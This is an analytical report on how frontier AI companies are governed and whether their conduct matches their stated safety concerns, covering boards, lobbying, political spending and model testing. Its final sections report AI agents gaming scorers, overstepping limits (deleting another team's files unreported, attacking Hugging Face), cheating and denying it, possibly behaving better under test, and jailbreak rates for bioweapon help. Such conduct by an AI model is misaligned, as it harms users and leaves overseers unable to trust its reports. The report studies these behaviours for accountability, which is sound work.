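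The trustees' backgrounds also matter a great deal. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four in office that October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The board's safety and risk committee then consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. All six have experience of high-stakes decisions, but none is mainly an AI safety researcher, so they may struggle to challenge Amodei if he says a model is safe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

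The trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. This keeps investors from packing the trust, but it also makes a bad choice hard for outsiders to correct. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

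### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changed

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the trust kept its four seats but the founders gained control of the other three.

| Directors | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust |
| Two | Holders of common shares | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders |
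| One | Investors with voting preferred shares | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders |

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share, which carries no right to profits. The public can buy voting shares but can't outvote the founders, however many they own. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but hold shares without ordinary votes. Both could still apply pressure because they supply Anthropic with computing power and money, but Zinner notes that the contracts alone don't show that any supplier has done so.

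The listing therefore makes it harder for investors to force Anthropic to release a profitable but dangerous model, but also harder to stop the founders if they want to release one. The founders' special share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so new shareholders could not replace the whole board at once.

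The trust's majority is also weaker than its four of seven seats suggest. Zinner reports that one of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may be able to choose only three directors freely. In October, one of the trust's four seats was also empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive normally broke ties. The trust's three directors could therefore have voted against a release and lost if the other two directors had sided with Amodei.

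Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could reportedly dissolve the trust, but Anthropic had not published the trust agreement that would explain how. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* therefore argued that the company had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders opposed. Mowshowitz concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

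OpenAI employees had to threaten to resign to bring back their chief executive in 2023, whereas Anthropic employees could vote alongside the founders. Anthropic's staff might well be more sympathetic to a decision made for safety reasons, since many joined because of the company's reputation for caution. But they would also have a financial interest in the outcome, because it would affect the value of their shares.

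### Google DeepMind's place inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so it has no separate shareholders and no independent body that chooses its directors. Its founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that year.

Google's safety councils are internal. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, if a model reached an alert threshold, bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council would review and approve the response. This wording doesn't specify which council has to agree or what happens if they disagree.

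Such councils can still be useful because their members can see unreleased models and understand the tests, and an executive who wanted to go ahead would have to reject colleagues' advice. But if Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected it, the councils could appeal only to Alphabet's board, not to an independent foundation or trust. The board's members have the ordinary duties of directors to shareholders, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes that elect them.

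Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind, under changes announced on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Chairs usually have less control over daily decisions than chief executives do, so the leader who speaks most often about AI's dangers may now have less say over releases. But his role as Alphabet's chief scientist could give him more influence over the rest of the group. If he and Pichai disagreed, Pichai would have the final say as Alphabet's chief executive.

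### One dominant shareholder at Meta and xAI

Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and controls most shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a "leadership team" would decide whether to approve a model, order more tests or halt its release. The Future of Life Institute could not tell who was on that team. Its membership matters less than it would at other companies, because Zuckerberg appoints the executives and can outvote all other shareholders when electing the directors who supervise him.

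Musk has similar control of xAI through its parent company, SpaceX. The institute found that xAI's 2025 framework did not name a body to oversee risk decisions. xAI reserved the right to decide that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024. Around that time, Musk was suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its public mission. A jury ruled against him in May 2026.

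When xAI dropped its benefit corporation status, it removed its directors' duty to consider the public and the legal protection that duty gives a cautious director. Keeping the status would not have given anyone the power to block a model, and Musk would have chosen xAI's directors either way. At Anthropic, by contrast, the trust can choose directors who take the company's public purpose seriously.

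### How staff can raise the alarm

Overseers can't stop a dangerous release that they don't know about, and management may not tell them. OpenAI's directors said in 2023 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not been candid with them. Staff therefore need a way to reach the board without going through management.

According to the Future of Life Institute's review of the 2025 frameworks, Anthropic let employees report breaches of its safety policy anonymously to the board, and barred contracts that could discourage them from speaking up about safety. OpenAI let staff read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so they could tell when management had rejected one, and promised to investigate every report. In 2024, after a public outcry, it stopped pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. xAI said its employees could tell government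 agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The institute found no reporting channels or protection from retaliation in Google DeepMind's or Meta's frameworks, though either company may have them elsewhere.

California's SB 53 sets minimum whistleblower protections for all five companies. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not require a board to act on the reports it receives. At Meta or xAI, a report to the board would still go to directors whom the dominant shareholder can replace.

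### The case for letting executives decide

Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard, argue that overseers who can override investors often damage the cause they are meant to protect. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months. The following year Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights.

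Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman stayed, the directors most worried about safety lost their seats, and leading safety researchers later left. He prefers Anthropic's structure because trustees who know others can remove them are less likely to go too far.

Executives also know more about their models than part-time trustees do, and can act faster. Fried warns that needing the trust's approval can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Speed can also help safety, for example if a company has to shut down an escaped agent within minutes. And the chief executive may be the cautious one. Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next model in November at considerable cost, and investors with more power might have tried to stop him.

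But these arguments support giving executives the power to stop a model more than the power to release one. Executives don't need a trustee's permission to hold a model back. A chief executive who wants to release one faces pressure to do so from rivals, customers and shareholders, and most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no say in the decision. Fried himself says that a structure has to work for decades and under less agreeable successors, which is also a reason to distrust one in which a founder can't be outvoted.

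His evidence is limited, too. He and Reiter found only three companies that had ever given such overseers power over investors, and Anthropic's have not yet faced a serious test. Overseers may also prevent bad decisions in private, where researchers can't count them. Ben & Jerry's independent board worked for two decades before its disputes with Unilever became public.

The failures at both companies followed drastic, public decisions that were hard to undo. OpenAI's safety committee can act more narrowly by holding back one model while leaving Altman in his job and the rest of the business running. Staff would have less reason to revolt over a delay of a few weeks, especially if the committee told them which test the model had failed and what would allow its release.

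## Whether conduct matches stated concern

In July 2026 a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company scored above a D+ on existential safety. Lobbying records, political donations and tests of the companies' models are further evidence of how far companies act on their stated concerns, and the same companies don't always do best on each.

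### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a company's models before release and whether its leaders speak openly about catastrophe. They grouped the indicators into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven reviewers graded the areas they knew best on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

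| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

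These grades come from the institute's table, and its written findings don't always match them. The institute writes that OpenAI earned a C+ overall, but OpenAI scored 2.28 points and a C+ is worth 2.3. It also writes that no company exceeded a C- on existential safety, although the best grade in the table was a D+.

The existential safety grade covers a company's strategy for controlling very capable AI, monitoring of models it uses internally, safety research and support for outside researchers. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. That seems harsh on Google DeepMind, which has published a long technical plan, though it leaves superintelligence for later work. One reviewer objected that research on models' inner workings can detect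 a problem without preventing it.

Anthropic and OpenAI got the same grade in this area, so Anthropic's lead comes mostly from other areas. For instance, it earned a B+ for information sharing, partly because it was the only company to publish both its models' standing instructions and a description of how the models should behave. Publishing these makes it easier for outsiders to hold Anthropic to account, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic could control a superintelligence better than OpenAI could.

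### How far to trust the grades

The publisher, an advocacy group, says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the publisher's concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. When the previous edition appeared, another reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said he wanted proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI was below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). A reviewer who applied that standard would fail every AI company.

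The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within an area, so one reviewer could give the most weight to a company's published research and another to its strategy. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 isn't meaningful, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is too large to be explained by reviewers weighting the indicators differently.

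Because most of the evidence was public, a secretive company could look much like a careless one. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and they took four of the bottom five places. Answering the survey was one of the 37 indicators. It also let the other five companies describe practices they had not published.

The evidence is now six months old, so the reviewers could not consider OpenAI's training halts, Anthropic's delay to its next model or DeepSeek's first safety framework.

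Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. It said its customers decide how to adapt and use its models, so they can add the safety controls they need. It also warned of the risk of a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. This is a fair reply to low marks for safeguards that only a closed service can enforce, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework. DeepSeek, which also develops open models, has since written one.

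### Promises and practice

Companies have a mixed record on their voluntary commitments. Most signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, but several had not. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got far less computing power than the company had promised. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

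These cases suggest that companies keep promises to publish documents more reliably than promises that require them to give up computing power, time or customers. OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on Astra, as its framework required, is an important exception. There may be others, because a company that quietly keeps a promise attracts little attention.

Written policies can also differ from daily practice. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Hugging Face incident in July showed that this was a serious gap.

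None of the companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. These trials compare what people can do with and without an AI system's help, for example on laboratory tasks relevant to making a pathogen. The omission is notable at Anthropic because Amodei particularly fears biological attacks. Anthropic has found that the trials take so long that newer models are available before they end. A company that releases a new model every few months will keep having this problem unless it slows down or finds a faster test.

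### Lobbying

A company that fears a danger but can't risk acting alone should welcome a law that makes its rivals act too. The institute's records show whether companies welcomed three American state bills. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an early attempt to regulate frontier models, in 2024, and SB 53 became law in its place the following year. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring independent audits. The table also covers the European Union's voluntary code of practice.

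| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | EU code, 2025 | SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Endorsed | Signed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Signed | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Signed | Trade group opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Refused | Trade group opposed |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No public position | Signed the safety chapter only | No public position |

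Of the leading AI companies, Anthropic has acted most consistently with its stated fears, at least on state legislation. It raised concerns about California's SB 1047 and helped shape the final version, and Amodei then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. The institute calls OpenAI an opponent of SB 53 in one place but lists no public position in its evidence. OpenAI did urge California's governor to align the state's rules with federal and international ones instead of adding its own. Altman has changed his position more clearly. In 2023 he asked the Senate for federal licensing and outside audits, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Models had become far more capable in between, so given his stated fears, the case for licensing should have grown stronger.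 OpenAI has since moved back towards regulation by endorsing SB 315 and calling for shared limits on superintelligence.

In the year Altman signed the statement on extinction, OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. It argued that general models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless somebody adapted them for particular uses. That exemption would also have covered GPT-4's successors, which Altman could have worried about even if he believed GPT-4 was harmless.

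At Google, the gap is between the head of the AI laboratory and the parent company. Hassabis has proposed an American body whose safety tests could eventually become compulsory, while trade groups representing Google opposed SB 53 and SB 315. He could reasonably prefer one national system to fifty state ones, and Google called for federal leadership in 2025. But the trade group TechNet also objected to the content of SB 53, arguing that its disclosure rules could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. Trade groups speak for many members, so outsiders can't tell how hard Google itself pushed. The reviewers called Google "largely uncooperative on policy".

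Meta's opposition to most of these rules fits Zuckerberg's belief that centralization is more dangerous than the risks the rules address. Such consistency doesn't make a company safe, because the belief may be wrong. Musk personally supported SB 1047, but xAI has been largely silent since. His estimate of a 10% or 20% chance that AI ends humanity would seem to justify taking a position on SB 53.

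Chinese companies have fewer chances to lobby in public, but they can help write technical standards. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on the basic security of generative AI, and Alibaba helped draft a binding one on labelling AI-generated content. DeepSeek's standard doesn't mention the risks of frontier AI, so this work is little evidence of how either company views extinction risk.

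### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's reputation as the strongest supporter of regulation suffered in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Many safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

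The word "imminent" could exclude serious misalignment risks. Suppose evaluators found that a model was subtly sabotaging the training of its successors. The harm might be enormous, but it could be years away and depend on models that did not yet exist. A court might well decide that the risk was not imminent, so the company could keep using the model.

Independent evaluators would examine each developer and its models, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. But evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators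 or decide what counts as a safe model.

Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and SB 315, both of which the company had endorsed. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. He added that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving it available.

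Hashim says Anthropic's draft bill has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research, which are among the company's main stated concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Days later, Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

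Anthropic had a reason to want limits on the government's power, because in June the Commerce Department had made it suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company now fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. But Amodei also lists the seizure of power among AI's dangers, and someone with that fear could sincerely want a court to check an executive order.

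Even so, that concern doesn't explain why evaluators shouldn't need a licence. Amodei seems to have changed his mind on this, or lost an earlier argument inside the company. His November principles for legislation, which include licensed evaluators and let states set stricter rules, match his stated fears much better than the October draft did. Lawmakers will learn which version Anthropic supports when it sends them a new draft.

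### Money in elections

American companies and their leaders can also influence the rules by spending money to help candidates. Much of this money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

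Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million.

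Anthropic itself pledged $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a related non-profit, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections. That condition has a limited effect, because the group can use Anthropic's money for lobbying and spend more of its other donations on candidates.

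The two networks' most expensive clash was over the congressional primary of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Sledge counted $21.3 million in spending on the race, about 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries. According to Stan, Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

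Brockman's donation to Leading the Future is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's recent statements. The Future of Life Institute describes the group as a campaign against "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. In November 2026 Brockman signed a plan that would require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability limit. He said he donated in a personal capacity, and OpenAI said no outside political group represented its views.

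In June, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more to Leading the Future, which had expected another $25 million from him. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Brockman did not say that he had changed his mind about regulation. Some OpenAI employees pooled more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC opposed to Leading the Future.

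Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both sides' spending as an attempt to buy influence. The centre, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the elections. Anthropic's spending does match its stated wish for stronger rules. If Leading the Future's donors also fear extreme risks, their spending conflicts with that fear. But the centre's objection bears directly on OpenAI and Anthropic's shared fear that AI will concentrate power in a few hands, because a few people used wealth from AI to influence who would write the laws on it. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

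### How often the models cheat

The companies' products provide evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone says. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, launched a public tracker. It includes a test for "reward hacking", in which an agent fools whatever scores its work instead of doing the job properly, and for agents that overstep limits to reach a goal.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran 25 such scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

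| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The OpenAI and Google figures from November come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the rest come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and the Chinese developer Moonshot cheated often, though less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

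These results measure how models behave, so they are limited evidence of a company's motives. A company unconcerned about extinction would still want agents that don't delete customers' files, so a low score may just reflect good engineering. Google DeepMind's results support this caution, because one of its models cheated almost eight times as often as another under the same leaders and safety policies.

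Low scores on one test also don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, yet the company's newest model did best in December. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem since, or the model may behave better when it recognises a test. That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

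Gray Swan also tests how often people can trick models into helping with biological weapons. Attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's safeguards (1 − 0.971²⁴ ≈ 0.51). A company worried about engineered pandemics would also need to notice and block people who keep trying.

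### Explaining the gaps

One explanation is that talk of extreme risk is marketing. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than others even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Mistral's Arthur Mensch has called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" and thinks such fears help large companies against smaller rivals.

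This could explain why companies publish safety documents more readily than they give up computing power. It is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's costly training delays. It is also a poor explanation for support for SB 53, because that law's main duties fall on large developers and would do little to shut out start-ups.

Competitive pressure is another explanation. A chief executive may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still believe that stopping alone would only help a rival. This explains why companies weakened their pause promises and why some ask governments to slow everyone down. It doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google lobbied against rules such as SB 1047, which would have bound their American competitors equally, unless they were worried about Chinese competitors.

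Companies may also disagree about what reduces risk. Someone could oppose SB 53 in good faith because they think fifty sets of state rules would exhaust safety staff without making models safer. Zuckerberg and Mensch have opposed strict rules fairly consistently, as this explanation would predict. But their beliefs also suit their companies' commercial interests, so their consistency can't show which matters more to them. Better evidence comes from cases where belief and interest conflict, such as xAI's apparent lack of a safety team despite Musk's warnings.

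People within a company also disagree with one another. Hassabis doesn't control Google's lobbying, and at OpenAI, Brockman and the employees who funded the Guardrails Alliance paid for opposing campaigns. The alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led Brockman, the company's president, to drop his second donation. If so, employees with far less money than Brockman helped change how he spent his.
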